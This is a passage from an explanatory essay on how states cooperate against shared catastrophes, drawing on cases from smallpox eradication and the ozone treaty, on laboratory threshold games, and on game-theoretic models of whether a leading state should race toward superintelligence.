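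Smaller asteroids are much more common, and for them the share matters. In late December 2024 a NASA-funded telescope in Chile found an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that later observations showed to be about 60 metres wide, big enough to wreck a city. By 18 February 2025 NASA put the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 at 3.1%, the highest it had ever recorded for an object of that size. More observations reduced the estimate to almost nothing within a week.

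While the alert lasted, the possible impact points lay along a band from the eastern Pacific across northern South America, the Atlantic, Africa and the Arabian Sea to South Asia. The United States, the only country that had ever moved an asteroid, was outside it. In terms of narrow national interest, it would have gained almost nothing from a deflection, so it would have needed another reason to act, such as payment, goodwill or the value of practice. A push that was too weak might also have moved the impact from one country to another, so the countries along the band would have wanted a say. Still, the search that found the asteroid served them all, and the United States had been funding it for its own safety.

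### Smallpox

In 1967 smallpox was still killing perhaps two million people a year, and countries that had got rid of it had to keep vaccinating in case a traveller brought it back. They could stop only when the last infected country was free of it, which makes eradication a weakest-link problem.

The smallpox eradication campaign that the World Health Organization began in 1967 cost about $300 million. Roughly a third came from abroad, and the rest came from the countries where the disease was still spreading. The United States had been spending about $150 million a year on vaccination, quarantine checks and the treatment of people whom the vaccine harmed. Eradication made that spending unnecessary, so the United States could have paid for the entire campaign, recovered the money in about two years, and saved money every year after that. Even so, the World Health Assembly approved the campaign's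 budget in 1966 by only two votes. A failed effort to eradicate malaria had left many governments doubtful that eradication was possible.

American money alone could not have eradicated smallpox. Vaccinators had to find every outbreak and vaccinate the people around it, even during civil wars, and only the governments concerned could let them in. The last person to catch smallpox naturally was a hospital cook in Somalia in October 1977. If Somalia had refused to take part, every other country would have had to keep vaccinating.

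The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to eradicate smallpox during some of the worst years of the Cold War. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed worldwide eradication in 1958, and the Soviet Union later donated more than a billion doses of vaccine. An American, D. A. Henderson, ran the campaign, and the US Centers for Disease Control led the work in West and Central Africa. Each country wanted to end the disease for its own benefit. They needed little trust in each other, because the Soviet vaccine worked whatever the motive for donating it, and anyone could see whether cases were falling.

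Vision of Earth's short essay *Cooperate or perish* suggests that biotechnology and artificial intelligence may also pose weakest-link problems, since one country that permits dangerous research puts all the others at risk. If so, these problems are harder to solve than smallpox was, because Somalia did not want to keep the disease and needed only help, whereas a government that permits dangerous research presumably wants something from it.

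### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts. A tonne of CFCs does the same damage whichever country releases it, so protection depends on all countries' combined efforts.

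The American government calculated what that protection was worth to it. In May 1987, four months before countries signed the Montreal Protocol, Thomas Moore of the president's Council of Economic Advisers asked that a briefing for other officials include a paragraph on costs and benefits. In *Ozone Background Paper*, Moore (1987) proposed what he called a lower bound on the benefits. According to a risk assessment by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), a freeze on CFCs followed by a 20% cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths. Five days later, the Domestic Policy Council's *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), notes for a White House meeting, called the costs of inaction "potentially enormous".

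In its fuller estimate, the EPA compared the treaty with the United States making the same cuts alone. The table shows the expected ozone loss and the EPA's figures for the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein reported them in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007).

| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | – | 1,373 | 3,575 |
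| Costs | – | 21 | 21 |
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By these figures, the United States would have got back about 65 times its costs by acting alone. But this would mainly have delayed the loss of ozone. Other countries' emissions were growing, so by 2100 the ozone layer would have been almost as thin as if the United States had done nothing. Cooperation was worth a further $2.2 trillion to the United States, so it had good reason to help pay other countries' costs and to press them to join.

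The numbers are somewhat suspect. Sunstein notes that the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good, and the agency did not complete its *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988) until nearly eleven months after the signing. Much also depended on how officials valued the distant future, since the projection of more than five million American deaths from skin cancer ran to 2165. The economist Stephen DeCanio has argued that the administration's decision to weigh all generations equally made the case for regulation overwhelming. A steep discount on later lives would have greatly reduced the estimated benefits, though they started far above $21 billion.

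Some other governments had less to gain. Skin cancer mainly threatens people with light skin, and poorer countries wanted refrigerators and air conditioning. China and India pointed out that countries with less than a quarter of the world's people had used over 90% of its CFCs. The treaty let developing countries increase their CFC use for ten years before they had to cut it. A fund, initially of $400 million, then helped them pay to switch to substitutes. These were side payments, meaning money, technology or access given to a state to make joining an agreement worthwhile.

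The treaty also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside it. A country that refused to join would lose both a market and a supplier, and the loss would grow as more countries signed. The restrictions reduced the risk that factories would move abroad, which had worried DuPont, the largest producer. The richest countries wanted the treaty for themselves, which made it easier to impose these restrictions and to provide the money that made joining cheaper.

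### Why the United States accepted Montreal and rejected Kyoto

The United States had pushed for drastic action on ozone while Britain, France and Italy urged delay. When governments met in Kyoto ten years after Montreal to agree on cuts in greenhouse gases, European governments pushed for action and the United States was reluctant. The US Senate had voted 80 to 2 in 1987 to ask President Reagan for strong action on ozone, but in 1997 it voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would hurt the American economy or exempt developing countries.

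Sunstein thinks the main reason was that American officials expected Montreal to bring large benefits at little cost, and Kyoto to bring small benefits at great cost. He cites William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, whose most likely estimate put the cost of Kyoto to the United States at $325 billion. The cost to the world as a whole was lower, at $217 billion, because countries such as Russia would profit by selling emission permits. Russia had agreed not to exceed its 1990 emissions, but a collapsing economy had already cut them by 30%. Germany promised an 8% reduction after reunification had already reduced its emissions by 10%. China and India promised no reductions. Some influential studies found that the United States would lose from the treaty even if every party complied.

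The United States gained from cutting CFCs whatever other countries did, so for it ozone was close to Harmony, in the terms used earlier. American officials saw Kyoto as more like Deadlock. Neither was the standard prisoner's dilemma that people tend to assume underlies environmental treaties.

This explanation fits well, but it rests on two cases, and they differ in other ways. Daniel Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that Sunstein underestimated how many more activities cause climate change than ozone depletion, and how much more countries must do to deal with it. Sunstein himself says industry and the public played a large part. Americans had halved their purchases of aerosol sprays before any ban, because skin cancer was easy to picture and the sprays were easy to give up. DuPont opposed strict controls until it had made progress on substitutes, and then it stood to gain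 from a worldwide market for them. In both cases the country's calculation favored the same policy as its companies' calculation, so it's hard to say which one moved the government. The British government, by comparison, opposed strong controls on CFCs while Imperial Chemical Industries, a major producer, had an export trade to protect, and changed its position when the company saw that it could profit from the alternatives.

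### Cutting emissions alone

*Does Unilateral Decarbonization Pay For Itself?* (Bilal and Känzig, 2025) argues that the largest economies gain substantially by cutting greenhouse gases on their own, though economists have usually assumed that no country does. The paper calculates a domestic cost of carbon, which is the harm that one extra tonne of carbon dioxide does to a single economy. This cost is $226 for the United States and $216 for the European Union. The harm to the whole world is $1,367 a tonne, so America's share, the *a* in the rule, is about 17%.

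Bilal and Känzig compared these figures with the cost of increasingly difficult emissions cuts, spread over the years to 2050, to find how far each economy should go. Cleaning up part of electricity and transport costs nothing extra at today's prices. Beyond that, the cost rises steeply, to more than $240 a tonne for machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air. The cost of cutting another tonne matches the benefit when the United States has removed 86% of its emissions and the European Union 84%. Smaller economies would stop much sooner because they receive a smaller share of the benefit. The European result is rougher than the American one because both use an American cost curve.

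Their results depend on their estimate of damage, which, like their earlier work, uses global rather than local temperatures. They found that 1 °C of extra global warmth, for example from El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific, lowers output per person in both economies by more than 10% at its worst. When they used local temperatures, the domestic cost was only $22 a tonne for the United States and $28 for the European Union. The United States would then cut about 30% of its emissions, compared with 23% if warming did no damage at all.

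The finding drew criticism as soon as the first version appeared in 2024. The Breakthrough Institute's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus* criticized it for lying far outside the range of earlier estimates. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't identify an error. Curtin and Burgess (2026) raised a more serious challenge in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*. They reran several well-known studies and concluded that the data contain too little signal, and too many economic disasters and miracles, to support precise estimates. According to Roger Pielke's *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, they found that a few observations drive Bilal and Känzig's result, and that the worldwide cost falls from over $1,200 a tonne to $149 when local temperature replaces global temperature.

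The second finding is less damaging than it sounds, because Bilal and Känzig had already reported a similar drop and attributed it to extreme weather that local temperatures miss. Pielke replies that an economy responds to its own weather. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a French research centre, thinks the global method may catch shocks that spread between countries, which local studies miss, but that it hides differences between places.

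America's 17% share of $149 would be about $25 a tonne, so the case for deep cuts by one country depends on which method is right. Bilal and Känzig's study uses only about 60 years of global temperature data, and they advise some caution themselves. Curtin and Burgess do not deny that emissions do harm, and Garvin Jabusch makes the same point against readers who took their paper as proof that the damage is small. A government can reasonably conclude that the cheap cuts are worth making alone and that nobody yet knows how much further it should go.

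### Counting only living citizens

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley applied a similar test to existential risk in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They asked what the United States should spend to reduce the risk if it used its ordinary methods of cost-benefit analysis and counted only Americans alive today. Many people who want more spending on these risks appeal instead to the vast number of future people who would otherwise never live.

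Shulman and Thornley suggested that a set of measures costing at most $400 billion over a decade could lower the chance of an existential catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Among about 330 million Americans, that would save 330,000 lives on average, at $1.2 million each. In 2021 the US Department of Transportation was willing to spend up to $11.8 million to prevent a death. The department bases such figures on what people accept or pay for small changes in their own risk, such as the extra wages in dangerous jobs. Shulman and Thornley concluded that the government should spend far more than it does, even after allowing somewhat for lower values of a life and for discounting.

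The estimated 0.1-point reduction in risk is the weak part of the argument. Nobody can measure how much a programme reduces a risk that has never come about, and the background estimates are informed guesses. Shulman and Thornley drew on the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Someone who thinks the true figure is a hundred times lower won't believe that $400 billion could lower it by 0.1 points. But there is a fair margin for error, since with each life valued at $11.8 million, the spending would break even if it lowered the risk by only 0.01 points.

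Domestic spending also reduces some risks more than others. Better vaccines and early detection of new diseases protect Americans wherever an outbreak starts, but spending at home does much less to reduce the risk from a careless laboratory in another country or a rival's AI programme. Even when an analysis favours spending, a government may not act on it. The ozone analysis persuaded officials who were already deciding whether to sign an agreement, and industry had stopped fighting them. A government considering engineered pandemics usually has neither advantage, and its successors will get most of the credit for any disaster it prevents.

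### Where there was no military prize

A state gave up very little power by helping to end smallpox or replacing CFCs. Smallpox did not make any country stronger, and a better refrigerant did not threaten anybody. A rival that cheated did some harm to everyone's health, but it could not use its gains to dominate other states.

States were more willing to eradicate smallpox than to give up the virus, which had some military use. The Soviet Union supplied more than a billion doses of smallpox vaccine. But Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet biological weapons programme who defected in 1992, said that it had also produced the virus by the tonne as a weapon, and had carried on after the world declared the disease eradicated.

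The rule for acting alone has to count such losses as costs. In the first example, a state that received a quarter of a total benefit of 100 spent 20 and gained 5. If the same step also gave a rival a military advantage that the state would pay 10 to avoid, the full cost would be 30, more than its benefit of 25, and it would not act. With advanced AI, that extra cost could be by far the largest part of the total.

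## Does a shared danger make a group cooperate?

Most existential risks are too expensive for one state to remove alone. When several states must share the work, each has a reason to leave it to the others. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett (2013) found that fear of a catastrophe can lead states to cooperate anyway if they know how much effort is needed to prevent it, but usually can't if they don't know.

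### When states know how much is enough

Suppose ten states must together contribute 100 units of effort to prevent a disaster. Each state loses 1 for every unit it contributes, and another 50 if the total falls even slightly short. When each contributes 10, no state wants to give less, because a state that withholds one unit saves 1 and loses 50. The states therefore don't need to punish cheats.

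This is an equilibrium, but there is another. If the other nine give nothing, a state would have to give all 100 units to avoid a loss of 50, so it gives nothing too. The states are in a trust dilemma. They all prefer the equilibrium in which each gives 10 to the one in which each loses 50, so they only have to agree on it and believe one another. A treaty can achieve this much more easily than it can stop states from cheating when they would gain by it.

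The states may still disagree over how much each should give. Any division that adds up to 100 is stable as long as no state gives more than 50. A state might therefore avoid contributing if it could convince the others that it never would, because the other nine would each rather give about 11 than lose 50.

Barrett responds that treaty members can put this pressure on any state that leaves. By his reasoning, if one state in the example above leaves the treaty, the other nine should cut their joint contribution from 90 to just over 50. The state that left must then contribute the remaining 49 or so units, and it will, because it would lose 50 in the disaster. Since leaving would raise its contribution from 10 to about 49, it has no reason to leave. But this argument works only if the nine can commit themselves first. If the outsider commits first, the nine must make up the shortfall instead.

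Even when countries know the threshold for a catastrophe, cooperation isn't always stable. In one of Barrett's examples, 20 countries can prevent a climate catastrophe with cuts that cost each of them 450. The cuts also slow gradual warming, but each country gets only about 30 in benefits from its own cuts, and the other 19 get the rest. A country therefore makes its share of the cuts only if the catastrophe would cost it about 420 or more. Together, the countries would gain from preventing a catastrophe that cost each of them as little as 50, so they face a prisoner's dilemma when the cost to each is between 50 and about 420.

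### When nobody knows how much is enough

If the threshold for the ten states could instead lie anywhere between 50 and 150 with equal chance, it would still average 100. Once the total had passed 50, each further unit would lower the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That reduction would be worth 5 to the ten states together but only 0.5 to a single state, which is half of what a state gives up by contributing the unit.

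| Each state gives | Total | Chance of disaster | Average loss to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 150 | 0% | 15 |
| 10 | 100 | 50% | 35 |
| 5 | 50 | 100% | 55 |
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 50 |

The states do best as a group if each gives 15. But a state that gives 14 while the others give 15 saves 1 and adds one point of risk, so its average loss falls to 14.5 and every other state's rises to 15.5. The same reasoning applies to every further unit and every state, so they all give nothing and the disaster is certain. The states are now in a prisoner's dilemma, even though the disaster is no worse than before and preventing it costs no more per unit.

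Narrowing the range of possible thresholds can restore cooperation. If the threshold lies between 80 and 120, each unit a state gives lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points, which is worth 1.25 to that state. Each state then does best to give 12 if the others do. In this example, the range must be narrower than 50 units for cooperation to be worthwhile. A larger loss can also restore cooperation. With the original range, contributions of 15 each would be stable if every state would lose more than 100 in the disaster.

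Uncertainty about the threshold may matter even for existential risk, although extinction is about as large a loss as a state can suffer. The economist Martin Weitzman has argued for something like the opposite view in the case of climate catastrophe. Barrett points out that Weitzman's assumptions imply that each country would put its economy on a war footing whether or not others joined in. Those assumptions place no limit on how much people would give up to reduce the danger, and few governments behave that way.

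Existential risks are also very uncertain. Nobody knows how capable an AI system would have to be before people lost control of it. A state that stopped AI development somewhat earlier than planned might therefore reduce the estimated risk only slightly, even though stopping altogether might reduce it a lot.

In Barrett's model, uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be makes no difference, as long as the average loss stays the same and states care only about averages. His example is the Millennium Bug, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began. People knew the date but not how much damage to expect.

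Scientists could help by locating the threshold more precisely. Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a sudden change, which might give some warning. But Barrett notes that this signal doesn't always appear before a threshold, can appear when there is none, and comes late, when preventing the disaster has become expensive. He also jokingly suggests that countries could solve the problem by building a doomsday machine that would cause a catastrophe at an agreed level of greenhouse gases.

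### A state with less to lose

Suppose the threshold is exactly 100 again, but one of the ten states would lose only 5 in the disaster. Its share is 10, so it does better to give nothing and accept the loss, even though it knows exactly what will happen if the total falls short.

The other nine can still save themselves by giving about 11 each. They might also ask the tenth state for only 4 and make clear that they would not cover for it. It would then contribute, because 4 is less than the 5 it would lose in the disaster. Either approach works only if the others can replace most of its effort. If the disaster will happen unless that particular state holds back, and it would lose 10 by doing so, the others must offer it a side payment of at least 5. Each of them would still come out far ahead. The least exposed state can therefore demand payment for its cooperation, and it may ask for much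 more than 5.

### Threshold games in the laboratory

Experimenters have tested these ideas on people playing for real money. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave students in groups of six €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player could give €0, €2 or €4 to a common fund. If the fund reached €120, players kept whatever they had not given. If it fell short, they had a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of losing everything they had left, depending on the group.

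Five of the ten groups facing the 90% risk reached the target, and most groups facing the lower risks did not. The failures partly made sense. A player who gave a fair share of €20 kept €20 if the group succeeded. If nobody gave anything, each player would keep an average of €4 at the 90% risk, €20 at the 50% risk and €36 at the 10% risk, so groups facing the lowest risk were better off on average giving nothing. The failures at the 90% risk are more worrying because every member of those groups would have gained from success. Barrett blames the rules, which did not let the players talk, and thinks governments able to negotiate a treaty should find this version of the problem rather easy.

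Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, let players communicate. They put 400 German students in groups of ten, with ten groups in each of four versions of the game. Each player could buy up to ten chips for the group at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member, but if the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but neither was binding.

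When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. In both groups that failed, one player had given far less than promised. When the threshold was 150 but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the loss was €15 but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, no group gave enough to be sure of success, and only one reduced its risk of loss at all, to 93%. With both the loss and the threshold uncertain, three groups reduced their risk, the best of them to 80%. All four groups that had reduced their risk still lost when a computerised spinning wheel picked their thresholds.

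The incentives closely match those in the example of the ten states. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, an expensive chip within that range cost its buyer €1 and was worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group. Players facing an uncertain threshold knew that more was needed and proposed an average target of 166 chips, but they bought 77. A purely selfish player would have bought none, so they were still more generous than Barrett's model implies, though most of the chips they bought were probably the cheap ones.

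Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. Ten groups of ten students played the same game for each of five threshold ranges, with a certain loss of €15. Barrett and Dannenberg calculated that cooperation should be stable if the range was narrower than 15.8 chips.

| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
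|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The other six groups in the 145–155 version each had at least a 30% chance of avoiding the loss. Widening the range by only five chips at each end, to 140–160, left every group certain to suffer it. The results for the known threshold and the widest range are the same as in 2012, so the new evidence apparently comes from the three ranges in between.

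Barrett and Dannenberg compare their results with climate diplomacy. In 2009, governments agreed in Copenhagen that warming should stay below 2 °C, but their voluntary pledges were too small to achieve it. Scientists had suggested that the threshold for losing the great polar ice sheets lay between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that countries could agree that staying at 350 was best and still go past 550. The comparison is plausible, but the Copenhagen pledges might have been just as weak if everyone had known the threshold, because cutting emissions was expensive and some countries expected little harm.

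If the threshold is too uncertain to keep countries cooperating, a treaty can give them another reason to join. The Montreal Protocol did this with trade restrictions. Barrett and Dannenberg also cite MARPOL, a treaty that reduced oil releases from tankers by setting a technical standard. The standard became more valuable to each country as others adopted it, so countries had a reason to adopt it without knowing how much oil the sea could absorb.

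### Rich and poor players

The players in these games were all alike, so it was fairly obvious what each should give. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) studied unequal players in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*. Their 240 students played in groups of six, with €40 each and a target of €120 per group. A group that fell short had a 50% chance of losing everything. A computer made each player's first three moves. In the unequal groups, it took €12 from three players and nothing from the other three, so the "poor" started choosing with €28 and the "rich" with €40. Players in some groups could also announce, at two points in the game, how much they planned to give.

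| | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 of 10 groups succeeded | 7 of 10 groups succeeded |
| Unequal players | 2 of 10 groups succeeded | 6 of 10 groups succeeded |

Inequality seems to have made success harder, and pledges seem to have removed most of that difficulty. But each condition had only ten groups, so neither effect is certain. If inequality made no difference, a gap at least as large as the one between five successful groups and two, in the expected direction, would occur by chance about one time in six.

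If everyone gave the same amount from the fourth round onwards, the rich would end with €26 each and the poor with €14, the same as the poor could expect if nobody gave anything. The poor therefore had no financial reason to take part unless the rich gave more. In successful groups the rich did give more, averaging €3.17 in the first round in which they had a choice, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end, the rich in successful groups had given about as much in total as the poor. In failing groups the poor gave €18.17 each in total and the rich only €12.83.

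The rich and the poor also disagreed about fairness. Among the poor, 90% said the rich should give more in the rounds when players could choose, but only 62% of the rich agreed. Countries face the same question when they argue over past emissions. In another climate game, experimenters told some groups how the problem had arisen historically. In those groups, the poor gave much less, the rich gave slightly more, and the total rose a little. Reminding rich countries of their responsibility may therefore have more effect on who pays than on how much gets done.

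Poorer players often contribute more than their fair share, even when they can see that this is happening. University of Warwick's *When fairness is not enough* describes a game in which 240 people played in groups of four, two with £20 each and two with £10 each. The poorer players consistently gave a larger proportion of their money, and inequality grew most in the groups that succeeded. If players had given only what they considered fair, their groups would have failed. Whether the richer players had gained their money by luck or merit made little difference. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* repeated Milinski's game at the 90% risk and compared it with a version in which players started with different amounts, from €20 to €60. The burden fell unfairly in that version too.

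In all these games, rich and poor members faced the same risk if their group failed. When other experimenters gave poorer players both less money and a greater risk of losing it, cooperation collapsed. The rich gave proportionally less when they were safer, much like the state above that had only 5 to lose. This is the most discouraging laboratory result for anyone who hopes that a shared danger will move powerful states, because wealth and safety often go together in the real world. But the result depends on combining unequal wealth with unequal risk. When a later threshold game made only the players' risks unequal, groups succeeded as often as before, and the more exposed players gave more.

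### Leaving others to pay

A group can succeed despite one reluctant player, because the others can make up the difference. In *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, Milinski and Innocenti repeated the 90% game on a much larger scale, with 540 students in Nottingham in early 2023. Thirty groups of six played each of three versions. Players started with £40 and could not talk. In two versions, a group that fell behind schedule also suffered smaller losses along the way. Each member lost £1 every time in one version, while the losses in the other were £1, £4, £8 and £16.

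Milinski and Innocenti tested whether minor disasters would frighten groups into preventing the major one. Players gave more just before a possible loss and then cut back. These groups reached the target about as often as groups that faced only the final disaster. A small outbreak or a near miss may therefore produce a burst of effort without making states cooperate for long.

Many players gave less than their fair share of £20 and left others to cover the gap. Milinski and Innocenti call them extortioners. Holding back was usually profitable because a generous player does better by covering the gap than by letting the group fail. Each group had between zero and five extortioners. When there were too many, the others could not make up the shortfall and everyone was likely to lose, including the extortioners. The researchers applied the label afterwards to anyone who had given less than £20,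 so it does not show that a player was following a deliberate strategy. Some may just have been pessimistic about their group.

States might behave worse than individuals if people benefit from having a stubborn leader. *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* (Milinski, 2015) describes a version of the game with 18 players divided into six "countries" of three. According to Milinski and Innocenti, later work with representatives found that when some gave too little, the others made up nearly all of the difference. Everyone gained, but the stubborn representatives and their own groups gained most, so a group would have good reason to choose such a representative again.

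Talking seems to help people who are already willing to cooperate. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that groups did better when players could share how they felt and what they expected, even when they came from different cultures. Committed free riders ignored these messages, and the improvement came from the other players, who became more willing to keep giving after the group had fallen behind.

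### From students to governments

An experimenter can change one feature of a game and keep the rest the same, which nobody can do with world politics. The experiments therefore give good evidence that people cooperate less when they don't know where the threshold is, and weaker evidence about inequality. The threshold results are especially useful because they match a prediction Barrett derived from self-interest alone, and self-interest is at least part of what motivates governments.

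These experiments don't show how often governments would succeed, because losing €15 is very different from losing a country. The difference could work in either direction. A government might take the threat of extinction much more seriously than a student takes losing €15. It might also give up less to prevent it, because its leaders must find the money now and may have left office before the disaster comes. Tavoni and colleagues urge caution too. Their players knew the target and the odds exactly, while real warming involves unknown thresholds, gradual harm and unequal losses.

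Unlike the students, governments can also negotiate for years, pay reluctant states to join and restrict trade with those that refuse. But the computer showed players exactly what everyone had given, whereas a state can hide a weapons programme or a laboratory. Knowing the threshold is of little use if states can't tell whether their rivals are keeping their promises.

Perhaps the most important difference is that players in the games could not gain a military advantage. A student who gives €2 less becomes €2 richer, but this makes nobody else weaker. Experimenters added competition to one climate game, though winning still gave no student power over the others. Groups in that version reached the target somewhat less often, but the difference was not statistically significant.

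## Is a leading state better off racing or holding back?

A state that built superintelligence before its rivals might be able to dominate them, so it has a reason to race even if it accepts that racing is dangerous.

### The case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote the best-known version of the argument for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He expected superintelligence to bring "a decisive economic and military advantage", thought China could still build it first, and concluded that the survival of the free world was at stake. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness* on the Effective Altruism Forum, companies would build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work that people do, and AGI would speed up AI research so much that superintelligence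 would follow about a year later. If China got superintelligence first, it might set up a totalitarian world regime that nobody could overthrow.

Aschenbrenner thought superintelligence would be hard to control, but that people could probably do it if they put enough resources into the problem. He also thought a large lead would be decisive for safety, because a country well ahead of its rivals could slow down when the work became dangerous without falling behind. He has a financial interest in the subject. According to an Aalborg University reading list, he founded an AI investment fund that manages over $1.5 billion.

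The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in its title and says "it is imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". An article in Lawfare objects that AI has no clear finish line like the moon landing in the space race, which the plan takes as its model. It adds that weapons technology has usually spread quickly to other countries able to build it.

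Someone can favour racing without thinking that AI is safe. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) opposes racing but gives an example of why a state might do it. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that, if it holds back, China will build superintelligence instead, which would lead to either loss of control or Chinese military domination. If American officials consider those two outcomes equally bad, building is the safer choice for them, even though it puts everyone at risk.

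An agreement that brought the 20% below 10% would reverse this conclusion, but advocates of racing doubt that an agreement could do so. *Stop the AI Pause*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the Soviet Union ignored a treaty against biological weapons and raced to develop them.

Their objections are strongest against a country that stops alone. James Pethokoukis, also of AEI, wrote in October 2025 that a one-sided moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". He noted that the head of China's Alibaba had announced a plan to build superintelligence, with over $53 billion of investment, shortly after prominent scientists called for a ban. In a later article, *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington* (2026), he asks Americans to imagine that a Chinese company had unveiled a powerful AI system in late 2022.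 *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, argues against a bill in Congress on the same grounds, saying an American ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the risks.

However, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. Even Pause AI, which the article considers the most extreme group, wants a treaty that China would also sign. The article estimates that the safety rules people are proposing would slow US progress by perhaps 1–2%, compared with a tenfold US lead over China in computing power.

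The United States may also be able to compete with China without racing to superintelligence. Beall (2025) told Congress that the country is in two races, one against China for commercial and military advantage, and another that pits humanity against time and its own creation. Katzke and Futerman likewise think that the United States could try to keep a general technological lead without trying to be the first to build superintelligence.

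### Modelling the choice

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, began the formal debate. In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. The less care the winner takes, the greater the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. Teams that are more hostile to one another take less care, because they mind losing more. Teams may also take less care when they know how capable their rivals are, because a team that is slightly behind can then tell how much safety it must give up to get ahead.

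In that model, a disaster can never be worse for a team than a win by its most hated rival. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) removes this limit. The preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, considers two states that each choose once whether to race or pause. In the equations, a pausing state can still win, but it goes slowly enough to be completely safe. A racing state goes faster, and if it wins there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both states equally.

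A safe win is worth 1 to a state, and a catastrophe is worth −C, where C is the harm from losing control. If the rival wins safely, the state gets 1 − W. W is the winner's advantage, or how much better it is for a state to win safely than to see its rival win safely. When W is 1, a safe loss is worth 0. A government that considers a rival's victory as bad as an accident would then set C at 0. If C is instead 3, a catastrophe is three times as far below a safe loss as a safe win is above it.

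The chance of winning depends on the capability gap between the states and on how uncertain the race is. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + e^(−gap ÷ uncertainty)).

With no gap, each state wins half the time. With a gap of 0.2 and uncertainty of 0.1, the leader wins 88% of the time. Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as shifting the gap by 0.15 in the racer's favour. If the two states start equal, this raises the racer's chance of winning from 50% to 82%.

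Each state has two thresholds for C. Above one of them, it pauses if its rival pauses. Above the other, it pauses even if its rival races. Let q be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice. With W = 1, a 15% risk from racing and uncertainty of 0.1, the equations in the paper's appendix simplify to:

- pause alongside a pausing rival if C is above 5.18q − 1
- pause alone if C is above 19.73q − 1

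For equal states, q is 0.5. With a gap of 0.2, q is 0.12 for the leader and 0.88 for the weaker state. The table shows the resulting thresholds.

| | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal states | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Leader, gap of 0.2 | none | 1.4 |
| Weaker state, gap of 0.2 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible "worlds". If two equal states put C below 1.6, they are in the Preemption world, where both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the Trust world, where each pauses if it expects the other to pause. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does.

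The fourth world, Subversion, arises only when there is a gap between the states. With a gap of 0.2 and C at 3, the leader pauses and the weaker state races. The table below gives the average value of each outcome, with the leader's figure first.

| Gap of 0.2, C = 3 | Weaker state pauses | Weaker state races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.45, 0.15 |
| Leader races | 0.39, −0.41 | 0.30, −0.35 |

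The leader does better by pausing, whatever the weaker state does. It will probably win anyway, so racing adds little to its chances and raises the risk of a catastrophe. The weaker state does better by racing either way. If both pause, it has only a 12% chance of winning. Racing while the leader pauses raises that to 38%, a gain that slightly outweighs the added risk. The chance of a catastrophe is about 6% if only the weaker state races, compared with 15% if both do.

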